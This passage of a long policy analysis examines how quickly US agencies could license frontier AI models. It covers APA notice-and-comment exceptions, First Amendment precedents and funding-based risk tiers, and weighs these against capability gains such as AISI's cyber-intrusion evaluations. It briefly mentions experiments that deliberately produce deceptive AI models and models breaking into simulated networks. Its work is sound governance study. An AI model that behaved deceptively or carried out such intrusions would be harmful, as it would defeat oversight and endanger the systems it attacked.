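The NSA had a similar dispute with university researchers in the late 1970s, when they began publishing strong encryption methods that the agency did not control. In 1978, at the NSA's request, the patent office issued a secrecy order to George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee who had applied to patent a cipher device. The office issued another order to a group of inventors in Seattle who had designed a cheap voice scrambler. Both orders caused a public outcry, and the government lifted them within the year.

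Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, then looked for an arrangement that researchers would accept. The American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up a study group that included mathematicians, computer scientists and the NSA's general counsel. In February 1981, the group recommended that authors voluntarily send papers on cryptography to the NSA before publishing them. The agency could ask for changes or a delay, but authors could refuse. Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he thought that even voluntary review would harm research and that the NSA had not shown a need for it.

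Some researchers took part, and others ignored the scheme without legal consequence. Its weakness became obvious in 1989, when the NSA objected to publishing a paper by Ralph Merkle, a cryptographer at Xerox. Xerox held the paper back, but someone who had received a copy for review passed it to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet.

Under the 1981 scheme, people were free to do the research, and the NSA asked only to see their papers. The reported request in 2026 was to stop the research itself, and it was much easier to arrange because the NSA needed the agreement of only three companies. Inman had to persuade a scattered profession, which took nearly three years from the first secrecy orders. The three companies also control tools that many other researchers use. An academic who disagrees with the NSA can still carry on with pencil and paper, as in 1981, but she would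 now be competing with people who have better models.

### First Amendment limits

A law that made AI research secret would have to satisfy the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Courts are especially suspicious of a "prior restraint", an order that blocks publication in advance. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a classified history of the Vietnam War, and some justices in the majority stressed that Congress had not authorised such an order.

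*United States v. Progressive* (1979) is the strongest precedent for the government. The journalist Howard Morland had worked out from public sources and interviews how a hydrogen bomb functions, and *The Progressive*, a monthly magazine, planned to print his article. The government sued under the Atomic Energy Act, which expressly allows it to ask a court for an injunction. Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction in March 1979. He distinguished the case from the Pentagon Papers case because Congress had passed a specific statute and because the article might help another country build a hydrogen bomb sooner, an irreversible harm.

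The injunction lasted about six months. In September, before the appeals court ruled, a newspaper in Madison published a letter containing much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and the magazine printed the article. The injunction was one trial judge's preliminary decision, so it does not bind other courts, and no higher court ever decided whether the judge was right.

The government would have a harder time with a paper on code-breaking, because Congress has passed no equivalent of the Atomic Energy Act for cryptography or AI. It could still argue that a working attack on a cipher used by every bank threatens immediate and irreversible harm, which is a better argument than it had in 1971. It would have difficulty showing such harm from a paper on a general training method, because the danger would depend on what other people later built with it.

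Requiring a licence to publish also raises a free-speech problem, which came up in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. In the early 1990s, the State Department told him that he needed an export licence of the kind required for weapons. He sued, and in 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court in San Francisco ruled for him by two votes to one. The panel held that the source code was protected speech and that the licensing system, which the Commerce Department had by then taken over, was an unlawful prior restraint. Officials had almost unlimited discretion, faced no firm deadline, and did not have to defend a refusal promptly in court.

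The full court withdrew that decision so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The Commerce Department then relaxed its rules, and the rehearing never took place. *Bernstein* is therefore not binding, though in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) another appeals court also held that the First Amendment protects source code. In 1978, Justice Department lawyers had similarly advised that the export rules of the time were unconstitutional if they required private scientists to get approval before disclosing their ideas about cryptography.

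Exempting controls on research papers from the APA would save time partly by avoiding court review, but the *Bernstein* panel objected to a licensing system with little court review. Congress could answer this objection by setting narrow criteria, requiring a decision within, say, 14 days, and making the government go to court to keep a paper secret. The government would still have to show that each paper it wanted to keep secret would cause serious harm.

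The First Amendment may protect doing the research less than it protects publishing the results. A law against running certain experiments on a large model regulates what people do with computers, and governments restrict dangerous experiments in other fields. A company could reply that asking a model to prove a theorem is closer to thinking than to handling a virus. Courts have not settled how to treat such a law.

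Informal pressure can also violate the Constitution. Officials may persuade a company to suppress speech but may not coerce it into doing so, as Techdirt explains in an article on the JAWBONE Act, a bill that Senators Ron Wyden and Ted Cruz released in June 2026. A friendly request to delay a paper is persuasion, but it would look like coercion if an official added that the company's next model might otherwise need an export licence.

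The companies are best placed to prove a threat, but they seem content to cooperate. An academic whose work a model refuses to help with would have more trouble doing so. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court held that people who blamed the government for social media companies' decisions to remove their posts lacked standing, because they had not shown that officials, rather than the companies' own policies, were likely to cause them further harm. Anthropic could similarly say that it would have adopted its new safeguards even without government pressure.

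### Risk tiers as a condition of funding

An agency that wants to sort research into tiers can avoid most of these problems by attaching the tiers to its grants. The best example is the US policy on dangerous biological research. The White House science office published a version in May 2024 that covered two categories of federally funded work. Category 1 covered experiments on listed germs and toxins that might, for example, make them more transmissible or more resistant to treatment. Category 2 covered work that could create or enhance a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic.

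A scientist would first assess her own project, and a review committee at her institution would check the result. For Category 1 projects, the institution would write a plan to reduce the risk, and the funding agency would have to approve it. Category 2 projects would also need a review by the agency's parent department, which would weigh the risks against the benefits. An institution that broke the rules could lose its funding.

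None of this required a rulemaking, because the APA exempts grants from notice and comment. The Department of Health and Human Services, the main funder of medical research, promised in 1971 to take comments on grant rules anyway, but it withdrew that promise in March 2025. Agencies can be slow even without required procedures. A federal advisory board recommended the main changes in March 2023, the science office took 14 months to publish the policy, and institutions then had a year to prepare. This took about 26 months in total, nearly as long as the 847 days (about 28 months) estimated for an ordinary AI licensing rule.

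President Trump changed the policy much faster. On May 5, 2025, the day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect, he signed Executive Order 14292, directing agencies to stop funding dangerous "gain-of-function" research, which makes pathogens more harmful, in countries of concern and other countries without adequate oversight. Agencies also had to suspend such research in the United States until a new policy was ready. The science office had 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy. The National Institutes of Health gave its grantees until June 30 to identify affected projects. Under the order, a grantee that violated the terms could lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

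Trump also acknowledged the limit of this method in the 2025 order. He asked for a strategy on dangerous research done without federal money, and told officials to propose legislation for any part of the strategy they lacked the authority to carry out. The government can require private laboratories to register certain dangerous pathogens only because Congress gave it that power in 2002.

A funding condition can sometimes reach beyond the project the government pays for. Under a 2014 version of the biological policy, an institution that accepted federal money for life-science research had to apply the safeguards to all its experiments of concern on 15 listed germs and toxins, including those with private funding. But in a 2013 case about grants for fighting AIDS abroad, the Supreme Court held that the government could not use a grant to control what an American organisation said outside the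 funded programme. A condition that bans publishing privately funded work might conflict with that ruling, while a requirement to contain a virus raises little difficulty.

The National Science Foundation could require its grantees to classify by risk tier any experiments that deliberately produce deceptive AI models, and to keep the riskiest ones on isolated computers. It could do this within months if it had agreed definitions of the tiers. The condition would bind a grant-funded university team working with a small model, but not a company that funded a much larger version of the same experiment with its own money. Agencies could put similar terms into their contracts with AI companies, but a company could turn down the work, as Anthropic did when it refused the Pentagon's terms.

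## Whether courts would let an agency skip notice and comment

Suppose Congress gave the Commerce Department clear power to license AI models but did not mention notice and comment. If tests had just revealed a specific danger and other developers were about to release similar models, courts would probably let the department issue a narrow rule without comment. If the department skipped comment on a full licensing scheme because it was worried about future models, courts would probably strike the scheme down. The department needs no comment period for an order to a single developer, or for export controls, which the Export Control Reform Act exempts.

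Agencies skip the proposal fairly often. GAO's *Agencies Could Take Additional Steps to Respond to Public Comments* (2012) found that they published no proposal for about 35 per cent of the major rules issued from 2003 through 2010, compared with 18 per cent in 1997. GAO's figure for 2013 to 2025 is 11 per cent, which is lower at least partly because it counts only interim and direct final rules.

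These figures are weak evidence that courts are lenient. GAO did not judge whether the agencies' reasons for skipping notice and comment were valid, and many such rules pay out money or carry out detailed instructions from Congress, so few people have reason to sue. A developer would have a strong reason to sue over a rule that kept its product off the market.

### Good cause

The most common ground for skipping comment is "good cause", which agencies cited for 77 per cent of the major rules in GAO's sample that were issued without a proposal. The agency must find that notice and comment would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest", and give its reasons in the rule. An agency with good cause can also make the rule effective immediately, without the 60-day wait for major rules. The Congressional Research Service's *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment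 Rulemaking* (2016), updated in August 2025, concludes that courts read the exception narrowly. According to the report, judges will probably decide for themselves after *Loper Bright* whether an agency's reasons amount to good cause, while still deferring to reasonable findings of fact.

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, explained all three grounds in *Mack Trucks, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2012). The EPA had ordered makers of heavy diesel engines to cut nitrogen oxide emissions by 95 per cent by 2010. One maker, Navistar, chose a technology that did not meet the standard and kept selling engines by using saved emission credits. When the credits ran low, the EPA issued an interim rule that let manufacturers sell non-compliant engines if they paid a penalty of $1,919 per engine. Competitors that had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on compliance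 sued.

The court struck down the rule. It held that comment was not impracticable, because the only emergency was the threat to Navistar's profits. Comment was not unnecessary either, because that ground covers only routine rules that matter little to the industry or the public. The third ground, that comment would be contrary to the public interest, applies only when notice itself would do harm, for example by letting people evade the rule before it took effect. The EPA also argued that the rule was temporary, but the court replied that agencies could then avoid comment on any rule by calling it interim.

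In *Sorenson Communications Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (2014), the same court required evidence that the emergency was real. The commission ran a fund that paid for telephone captions for people with hearing loss. Costs were rising quickly, so the commission restricted the service without taking comments first, saying the fund could run short. The fund had collected $128 million for the year and spent $70 million in six months. The court thought this might be cause for concern but not a crisis. The commission had not shown when the money would run out, whether that would happen before a comment period could end, or why it could not borrow or raise contributions in the meantime.

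The government won *Biden v. Missouri* in the Supreme Court in 2022. In November 2021, the Department of Health and Human Services had required health facilities that take Medicare or Medicaid money to have their staff vaccinated against COVID-19. It issued the requirement as an interim rule without prior comment, citing the Delta variant and the approaching winter. The Court voted five to four to let the rule take effect while the lawsuits continued. The majority accepted the department's finding that acting before the winter flu season would significantly reduce infections, hospital admissions and deaths.

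The dissenters pointed out that vaccines had been widely available for ten months and that the department had taken almost two more months to issue the rule after President Biden announced it. The majority did not think two months was too long to prepare a 73-page rule. An agency that needed a year to write an AI rule could not rely on that reasoning.

On the same day, the justices blocked a separate vaccine-or-test requirement for large employers in *NFIB v. OSHA* (2022). OSHA had issued it as an emergency standard under its own statute, which lets the agency act without prior comment against a "grave danger". The Court held that OSHA probably lacked authority for such a broad measure. An emergency rule can therefore be blocked over statutory authority, but the decision did not depend on whether the emergency justified skipping comment.

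The most helpful precedent for an AI regulator may be *Jifry v. FAA* (2004), which also concerned licences and national security. In January 2003, federal agencies issued rules, without prior comment, for revoking the certificates of pilots whom officials considered a security risk. Two Saudi pilots challenged the rules. The D.C. Circuit accepted that the rules were needed to prevent a "possible imminent hazard", although the agencies had issued them 16 months after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The government did not have to identify a particular plot, but it could point to a recent attack that had killed nearly 3,000 people. The rules also dealt with individual pilots rather than everyone who wanted to fly.

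### Rules that people could evade during the comment period

Developers might respond to a proposed licensing rule by releasing their models before it took effect. An open-weight developer could post its weights on the first day of the comment period, and nobody could recall the copies. The public-interest ground covers this kind of harm.

In the 1970s, courts accepted a similar argument about oil price controls, because sellers could have raised prices or withheld oil as soon as they heard that a rule was coming. But in *Tennessee Gas Pipeline Co. v. FERC* (1992), the D.C. Circuit rejected it for rules on pipeline construction, because companies plan such projects far in advance and the agency had no evidence that they would or could speed them up. The federal appeals court in San Francisco twice refused to accept that announcing new asylum rules would cause a surge at the border, again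 for lack of evidence. It reasoned that almost any proposed restriction gives people some reason to act early.

A finished model can be released quickly, so releasing one is more like changing a price than building a pipeline. The department would still need evidence that developers would rush releases to avoid the rule, such as a developer's planned release date or a record of developers bringing releases forward when they expected new rules. The argument for skipping notice and comment is weaker for hosted models, since a developer can switch one off when the rule takes effect.

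### Military and foreign affairs functions

The APA's notice and comment requirements do not apply to the extent that a rule involves a "military or foreign affairs function" of the United States. An agency can use this exception without showing an emergency, so officials might prefer it for a rule about AI and national security.

The APA's exception for military and foreign affairs functions is narrower than its wording suggests. The congressional committees that wrote the APA said that foreign affairs meant matters in which public rulemaking would clearly provoke "definitely undesirable international consequences", not everything with effects across the border. Some courts still use that test. The military exception can cover civilian agencies, but in 1995 a federal appeals court refused to apply it to rules for civilian contract guards at a nuclear weapons test site.

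In March 2026, a federal trial judge in Washington, D.C., rejected the Justice Department's claim that an interim immigration rule fell under the foreign affairs exception to notice and comment. The rule would have led the immigration appeals board to dismiss most appeals without considering them in full, according to *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration* (Hart-Curran and Kranz, 2026). The judge rejected the claim because accepting it would have exempted practically every immigration rule from notice and comment. The government has appealed.

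The same objection applies to AI, because if the risk that foreign spies might steal or use a model were enough, the exception would cover almost any rule about advanced technology. Commerce would have a better claim if the United States were negotiating limits on AI with China and a public proposal would reveal its bargaining position. A rule that carried out the resulting agreement might also qualify, but a licence meant mainly to stop Americans from misusing models at home would not.

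### Guidance that works like a rule

An agency can publish two kinds of guidance without comment, interpretive rules and policy statements. An interpretive rule explains a duty that a statute or regulation already imposes, and a policy statement describes how the agency expects to use its discretion. If the agency enforces either document as though it were binding, a court will treat it as a substantive rule, whatever its title.

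*Hoctor v. Department of Agriculture* (1996) shows why setting an AI threshold by guidance is difficult. A federal regulation required animal dealers to keep their enclosures strong enough to contain the animals. An internal memorandum added that fences around dangerous animals had to be at least eight feet high, and the department penalised a dealer in big cats whose fence was six feet high. The federal appeals court in Chicago ruled for the dealer because the department could not have derived the eight-foot minimum by interpreting the regulation. A strong fence might reasonably be seven or nine feet high.

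Suppose a statute required a licence for any model that "could materially help a novice to make a biological weapon". Commerce could issue guidance explaining that step-by-step laboratory instructions count as material help. It would probably need a rule to require a licence for every model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or scoring above 60 per cent on a certain test. It could use those numbers as a non-binding screen to decide which models to examine first, if officials were really willing to depart from them.

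### Orders to one company

Commerce could also begin with individual licensing orders, which need no public comment. If the statute prohibited releasing a dangerous model without a licence, officials could start deciding applications before issuing any general rule. They could not if the licence requirement depended on regulations that Commerce had not yet issued.

A developer that already had a licence would have more protection. The APA requires an agency to give a licence holder written notice and a chance to comply before it begins proceedings to suspend or revoke the licence, unless the violation was wilful or public health, interest or safety requires faster action.

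The department could not safely regulate the whole industry by sending every developer the same order. The D.C. Circuit considered a similar method in *City of Billings v. Transportation Security Administration* (2025). The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) wanted large airports to search workers entering secure areas. TSA could amend each airport's own security programme after giving the operator notice and a chance to comment. It amended all the affected airports' programmes this way, so only the operators had a chance to comment, and 170 of them responded.

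The court held that this was a substantive rule because it imposed new, enforceable duties across the country. TSA could not use its own regulations to avoid the APA, and it should have heard from the workers who would be searched. The court did not decide whether TSA could lawfully use the procedure for changes at a particular airport. By analogy, Commerce could halt one model based on its test results. But if it sent six leading developers identical letters requiring a licence for all future models, a court would probably call the letters a rule. Consulting the six companies privately would not fix this, because customers, researchers and smaller developers would have had no chance to comment.

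### Comment after an interim rule

An agency that issues an interim rule can take comments afterwards and replace it with a final one. In 2017, three departments issued interim rules that exempted employers with religious or moral objections from covering contraception in their health plans. The departments allowed 60 days for comment and then adopted final versions with only minor changes. Opponents challenged the final rules, and a lower court thought the departments had not kept an open mind. In *Little Sisters of the Poor v. Pennsylvania* (2020), the Supreme Court held that the APA contains no test of open-mindedness, and that the interim rules had given the public the information a proposal must contain.

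This makes an interim rule less risky, because a later final rule can survive even if the agency had no good reason to skip comment. But without good cause, the interim rule is still unlawful until the final rule replaces it. The federal appeals court in San Francisco had held in 2018 that the departments probably lacked good cause for the same interim rules. In *Mack Trucks*, the D.C. Circuit refused to excuse the EPA for skipping comment just because a properly proposed rule was on its way. A developer fined under an interim rule could keep challenging that rule after the final one was issued, as Sorenson did after losing payments under the interim restrictions on captioned phones.

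A "direct final rule" would be less useful. It takes effect after a waiting period unless somebody objects. If somebody does, the agency normally withdraws it and starts an ordinary rulemaking, and somebody would certainly object to AI licensing. In August 2026, the federal appeals court in New Orleans ruled for several states that had challenged an Energy Department direct final rule on cooking appliances, including gas stoves (Fifth Circuit, 2026).

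### A dangerous model, a general worry and a deadline

Suppose government tests show on March 1 that a new model can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen, and two other developers plan to release comparable models on March 22. On March 8, Commerce issues a six-month interim rule that bars the release of any model that tests show has the same ability until officials have checked its safeguards. The department starts taking comments the same day. It could answer all three *Sorenson* questions. The harm could begin on March 22, even a 30-day comment period would end too late, and requests for voluntary cooperation from the two developers had failed.

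This is a strong case for good cause, but the developers could reasonably argue that Commerce did not need a rule if it could stop each model with an individual order. The department would have to show that it could not find and test every similar model in time, and it would need to put its evidence before the court. Judges can examine classified material privately, so secrecy need not defeat the case, but merely stating that the evidence exists would probably not be enough.

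In the second situation, no model has yet shown the dangerous capability, but officials expect one to do so within a year because models are improving quickly. They may be right, and a forecast based on several generations of test results is better evidence than the commission had in *Sorenson*. But if officials expect the danger in a year, they have time to take comments for 60 days. A better argument would be that the whole rulemaking process takes more than a year, but much of that time is spent on drafting and White House review, which the government controls. If officials had been discussing the same danger for years, a court could conclude that they had created the urgency by waiting.

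Finally, Congress might tell the department to issue licensing rules within 180 days. A deadline alone is not good cause for skipping comment. In *Petry v. Block* (1984), the D.C. Circuit allowed an agency to skip comment because it had a short deadline, a complicated set of new duties, and only three staff for the work. A small AI office with 90 days to write several rules might succeed on similar grounds. A well-staffed department with 180 days would have more trouble, because it could fit in a 30-day comment period if the White House shortened its reviews.

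The FRONTIER Act's wording could also rule out the good cause exception, which does not apply when another statute itself requires notice or a hearing. If a court read the act's notice-and-comment clause as such a separate requirement, Commerce could not issue an emergency rule under the act, even after a frightening test result, and would have to rely on the act's emergency orders. If the court thought Congress only meant to refer to the ordinary APA process, the APA's exceptions would still apply.

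### What a loss in court costs

Besides suspending a rule during a lawsuit, a court can cancel it if the developer wins. Cancellation, or "vacatur", is the usual remedy. Courts sometimes leave a defective rule in force while the agency corrects it, but they do this less often when the agency took no comments beforehand. Courts can also disagree about the same measure. The Regulatory Review's *Week in Review* (2026) reports that a federal judge in Massachusetts struck down a $100,000 fee for H-1B work visas in June 2026, partly because the government had skipped notice and comment. Another federal court had earlier upheld the fee.

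| Rule | Issued | Court action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPA penalties for engines | January 31, 2012 | Struck down June 12, 2012 | Interim rule lasted 133 days |
| Captioned phones | January 25, 2013 | Struck down June 20, 2014 | Interim and final restrictions both failed |
| Vaccination of health workers | November 5, 2021 | Blocked in late November; allowed January 13, 2022 | Government won after a delay of about six weeks |
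| Airport worker searches | April 2023 | Struck down August 22, 2025 | Court left the rule in force while TSA prepared a new one |
| Immigration appeals | February 6, 2026 | Partly struck down March 8, 2026 | Blocked the day before it was due to take effect |

In the airport case, the court delayed the effect of its ruling because ending the searches might endanger passengers, so TSA lost but kept its rule. A court might do the same for an AI licence if the danger were well documented. That is encouraging for a security regulator, but the case is less encouraging about speed, since TSA took two and a half years to finish the rule even though it had left out the general public.

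Skipping notice and comment can lengthen the whole process if a court strikes down the rule. By the earlier estimate, an ordinary licensing rule would take effect after 847 days. Commerce could issue an interim rule 392 days sooner, on day 455, after a year of drafting and one 90-day White House review. Suppose a court struck it down 511 days later, as happened with the interim restrictions on captioned phones, and the department had done no work on a replacement. On the ordinary timetable, a new proposal would need another 482 days to become a binding rule. The lasting rule would begin on day 1,448, about 20 months later than if the department had taken comments from the start, and developers would need no licence for the 16 months between the court's decision and the new rule.

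Commerce could avoid most of this delay by publishing an ordinary proposal on the same day as the interim rule and working on both. The EPA did so in the engine case and had a final rule ready less than three months after the court struck down its interim rule. But in the final rule, the EPA rewrote one of its criteria without first proposing the change. In *Daimler Trucks North America LLC v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2013), the D.C. Circuit struck down the final rule too, 18 months after striking down the interim one. The EPA's lawyer conceded that by then Navistar's circumstances had changed and striking down the rule would do no harm.

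Agencies often don't finish the process once an interim rule is in force. GAO examined 77 major rules on which agencies had asked for comments only after issuing them. For 26 of them, including one that drew 4,627 comments, the agency had neither answered the comments nor issued a follow-up rule. An AI licensing office that did the same would save work at first, but it would have no final rule to rely on if it lost a court challenge to the interim rule.

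## Whether the delay matters, and whether it is worth its cost

On the ordinary timetable, an interim rule would bind developers 392 days sooner than a rule that went through notice and comment. At the recent pace, developers would release about seven record-setting AI models in that time. Whether binding them sooner is worthwhile depends on how much harm licensing would prevent in those 13 months and how much worse the rule would be without outside criticism.

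### How far models advance during a rulemaking

The research group Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. That month, OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. One of them, o1-mini, scored about 137. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released two years later, at 166.

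At 14 points a year, the best score would rise by about 32 points in the 847 days the ordinary rule takes in the earlier example. That is the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, and Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026.

The number of model generations that would pass in 847 days depends on what counts as a generation. Thirteen models set a record on the index between September 12, 2024, and June 9, 2026, an average of one every 53 days. At that rate, 16 more would do so in that time. But some records were small improvements, such as the half-point gain of OpenAI's o3-pro over o3, which is well within the margin of error. If a generation is a step like the one from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, which took OpenAI about 13 months, only two would pass.

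Scores on a single test can rise much faster. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems, some of which would take a specialist several days. *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) reports that the best model in July 2025 solved 6.3 per cent of them. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved 98 per cent, according to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*.

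The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch AI corrected 12 of the Tier 4 problems and removed seven in June 2026, as its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* explains. But the revision accounts for little of the rise. Even if no model could have scored on any of those 19 problems, leaving them out would have raised the 2025 result only to about 10 per cent. Models went from failing nearly every problem to solving nearly every one in 14 months, half the time the ordinary rule would take.

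Tests of hacking ability are closer to the dangers that licensing is meant to control. In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. AISI estimated that the attack would take a human 20 hours. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed the attack in three of ten attempts. No model had completed it before, though the network was weakly defended.

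AISI then built a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. On December 1, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reported that both models had broken into this network in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, never did. AISI had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer", according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026).

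Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 238 days before the December results. Two full White House reviews and a 60-day comment period take 240 days, two days longer. The December results do overstate what a criminal could do with the public versions, because AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards and the network had no active defenders.

Even specialists have trouble predicting the pace. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of the hacking tasks models could reliably complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Over 847 days, tasks would become about 11 times longer at the first rate and 60 times at the second. An agency that had based its economic analysis on the November figure would have needed to redo it three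 months later.

### Three routes from January 1, 2027

Suppose officials decide on January 1, 2027, that they want to license advanced models. They could start an ordinary rulemaking under an existing law, ask Congress for a statute that allows an interim final rule, or send a letter under the existing export powers. In the comparison below, the first binding duty begins when a developer first needs a licence, and the first review ends when officials decide whether that developer's model may go ahead. The dates exclude delays from lawsuits.

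No existing law clearly lets an agency license domestic releases of AI models, so the estimates for the ordinary route make the generous assumption that courts would accept an existing law as sufficient. In the early case, the agency drafts the rule in six months, there is no White House review, the public has 30 days to comment, the agency answers the comments in 60 days, and a 60-day wait follows. The total is 330 days, counting six months as 180. The late case takes four years, close to the average for the 16 rules that GAO examined in 2009.

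The early case for the new statute assumes that Congress passes it on July 1, 2027, with the threshold already in the text, and that the Commerce Department issues its interim rule 90 days later, effective immediately. In the late case, the bill becomes law on January 3, 2029, as the next Congress ends, and the department takes 13 months to issue the rule, about as long as Homeland Security took to publish its list of dangerous chemicals.

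For both routes, the first review takes 30 days in the early case, the most time developers now give the government under the voluntary programme. In the late case it takes two years, longer than the first pathogen registrations took but less than half the wait for the first approvals of chemical plants or e-cigarettes.

The letter-route scenarios start with a model that is already on sale and has alarmed officials. In the early case, officials follow the June 2026 timeline, when the letter came three days after the release and the controls lasted 18 days. In the late case, they spend 90 days testing the model before sending the letter and another 90 deciding on a licence.

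| Route | First binding duty, early | First binding duty, late | First review ends, early | First review ends, late | New record models before the duty binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rulemaking | November 27, 2027 | January 1, 2031 | December 27, 2027 | January 1, 2033 | 6 to 28 |
| New statute, interim final rule | September 29, 2027 | February 3, 2030 | October 29, 2027 | February 3, 2032 | 5 to 21 |
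| Export control letter | January 4, 2027 | April 1, 2027 | January 22, 2027 | June 30, 2027 | 0 to 2 |

The last column assumes one record every 53 days. Under the 847-day estimate for an ordinary rule, which falls between the two cases, the duty would start on April 27, 2029.

Even the late letter binds six months before the early statute, but it binds only one company. Other developers may soon have an equally capable model. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete AISI's April network, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

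The early dates for the other two routes are only 59 days apart, so a determined White House with the necessary legal power could nearly keep up with a fast Congress. In the early statute case, passing the bill takes six of the nine months, so a sponsor who spent another three months perfecting its exemptions could lose more time than the extra work saved.

A slow first review adds two years to either route, as much as a slow Congress would. Commerce could reduce that risk now, without issuing a rule, by hiring evaluators and agreeing on what test result would justify a refusal.

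Officials already examine leading models before release under the voluntary programme, so they would still have information about those models during the delay. The delay mainly postpones the power to refuse a licence to a developer who disagrees with them. That power matters most if a developer wants to release a model that officials consider dangerous, which is also when the voluntary arrangements are weakest.

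### Why fixed thresholds age

A rule can also be out of date by the time it takes effect. Suppose the department proposes to license models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations because models of that size can help with serious cyberattacks. If better training methods cut the computing power needed for the same ability to a third of what it was the year before, then after 847 days a developer could train an equally dangerous model without a license, using about 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, less than a tenth of the threshold.

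The threshold would also start to cover models that nobody is worried about. As chips get cheaper, more companies will be able to afford 10<sup>26</sup> operations for an ordinary product, and the licence office would have to process their applications too.

Training compute is also a poor predictor of how much computing power people will use when they run the model. In its April test, AISI let each model process up to 100 million tokens (short pieces of text) per attempt, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit. A user with a larger budget could therefore get more dangerous help from the same model.

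Replacing compute with a capability test would help, but once every new model passes the test, officials can no longer use it to identify the most dangerous ones. Tests also contain mistakes. In the June 2026 revision of FrontierMath, Epoch AI addressed errors in 42 per cent of the problems. Epoch AI could publish the corrected version as soon as it was ready, but an agency that had written the original problems into a binding rule would ordinarily need another rulemaking to change them.

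Congress can reduce this problem by defining the danger in the statute and treating the compute threshold as a starting value. The act could set the threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> operations and let Commerce raise or lower it by up to a factor of ten each year, through a notice that takes effect after 30 days. The public would comment afterwards, and a larger change would need ordinary rulemaking. In the example, the department could cut the threshold to a third of its previous level each year, well within its limit. The FRONTIER Act would not permit this because it allows only increases.

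This flexibility would also let an administration that disliked licensing multiply the threshold by ten every year until no model needed a license. Congress could prevent that by setting a maximum. It could instead define covered models relative to the best ones, as *Frontier AI Auditing* does by including any model up to a year behind them. Such a definition needs no updating, but a model that could help with a cyberattack in 2027 would fall outside it by 2029 and might still be just as useful to an attacker.

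### The case for slow procedure

Defenders of notice and comment think the added time produces a better rule. They argue that outsiders find mistakes officials miss, that published criteria let a company argue its model is safe, and that a rule with a full record behind it is harder for a court or the next president to remove. Like other critics of the June 2026 letter to Anthropic, the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objects to its lack of notice and published criteria. It argues that companies will try to game rules that look arbitrary, or comply with them only selectively. It also expects foreign governments to build their own AI if the U.S. government can cut off American models without giving a reason.

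The letter had faults that outside comments would probably have exposed. As R Street points out, it did not stop an American from asking the model questions and sending the answers abroad. Rival developers and independent researchers could have told the department that the same technique worked on other models, which according to the institute include OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Customers could have explained how much of their work would stop.

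However, a 30-day comment period would have publicized a weakness in a model that anyone could buy. Officials could have learned the most important practical fact, that Anthropic had no way to sort its users by nationality, with a phone call to the company before they sent the letter.

R Street's claim that export controls work only with a physical chokepoint is less convincing. Anthropic's servers were the chokepoint, and the company switched off both models within hours. The claim is more convincing for open-weight models.

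The voluntary testing programme is a better example of what can go wrong without public criteria. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House kept the framework secret and would not disclose who had seen it or when companies would use it. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. But the administration later declined to produce key documents, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

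Secrecy affects some developers more than others. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the large companies have read the framework, while the government largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A small developer cannot prepare for a test it has never seen or argue that the test measures the wrong thing. A coalition of groups from the left and the right wants the White House to publish the framework.

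The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) adds that the NSA director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency has both the expertise and the access to catch an error. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments. It accepts that this would take extra time and money but considers this manageable, because the centres already have defence contracts and secure facilities. Under this proposal, outsiders could check even a classified test without a public comment period.

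Much of what the defenders want takes little time. Once officials have criteria, they can publish them in a day, perhaps leaving out the details of the tests so that developers can't train models to pass them. They can also give written reasons in an emergency order. But collecting and answering comments from everyone affected takes months, and the case for waiting depends on what those comments would add.

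The evidence is mixed on whether the delay makes rules last longer. A full record can protect a rule from a later administration. In *State Farm*, the Supreme Court overturned an agency's repeal of a rule requiring automatic seat belts or airbags because the agency had not justified the change. The AI Diffusion Rule, made without prior comment, had no such record. But a new administration can decline to enforce even a rule with a full record, and comments don't protect a proposal that officials abandon, such as the 2024 proposal on reporting training runs.

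### The reply that harm may come first

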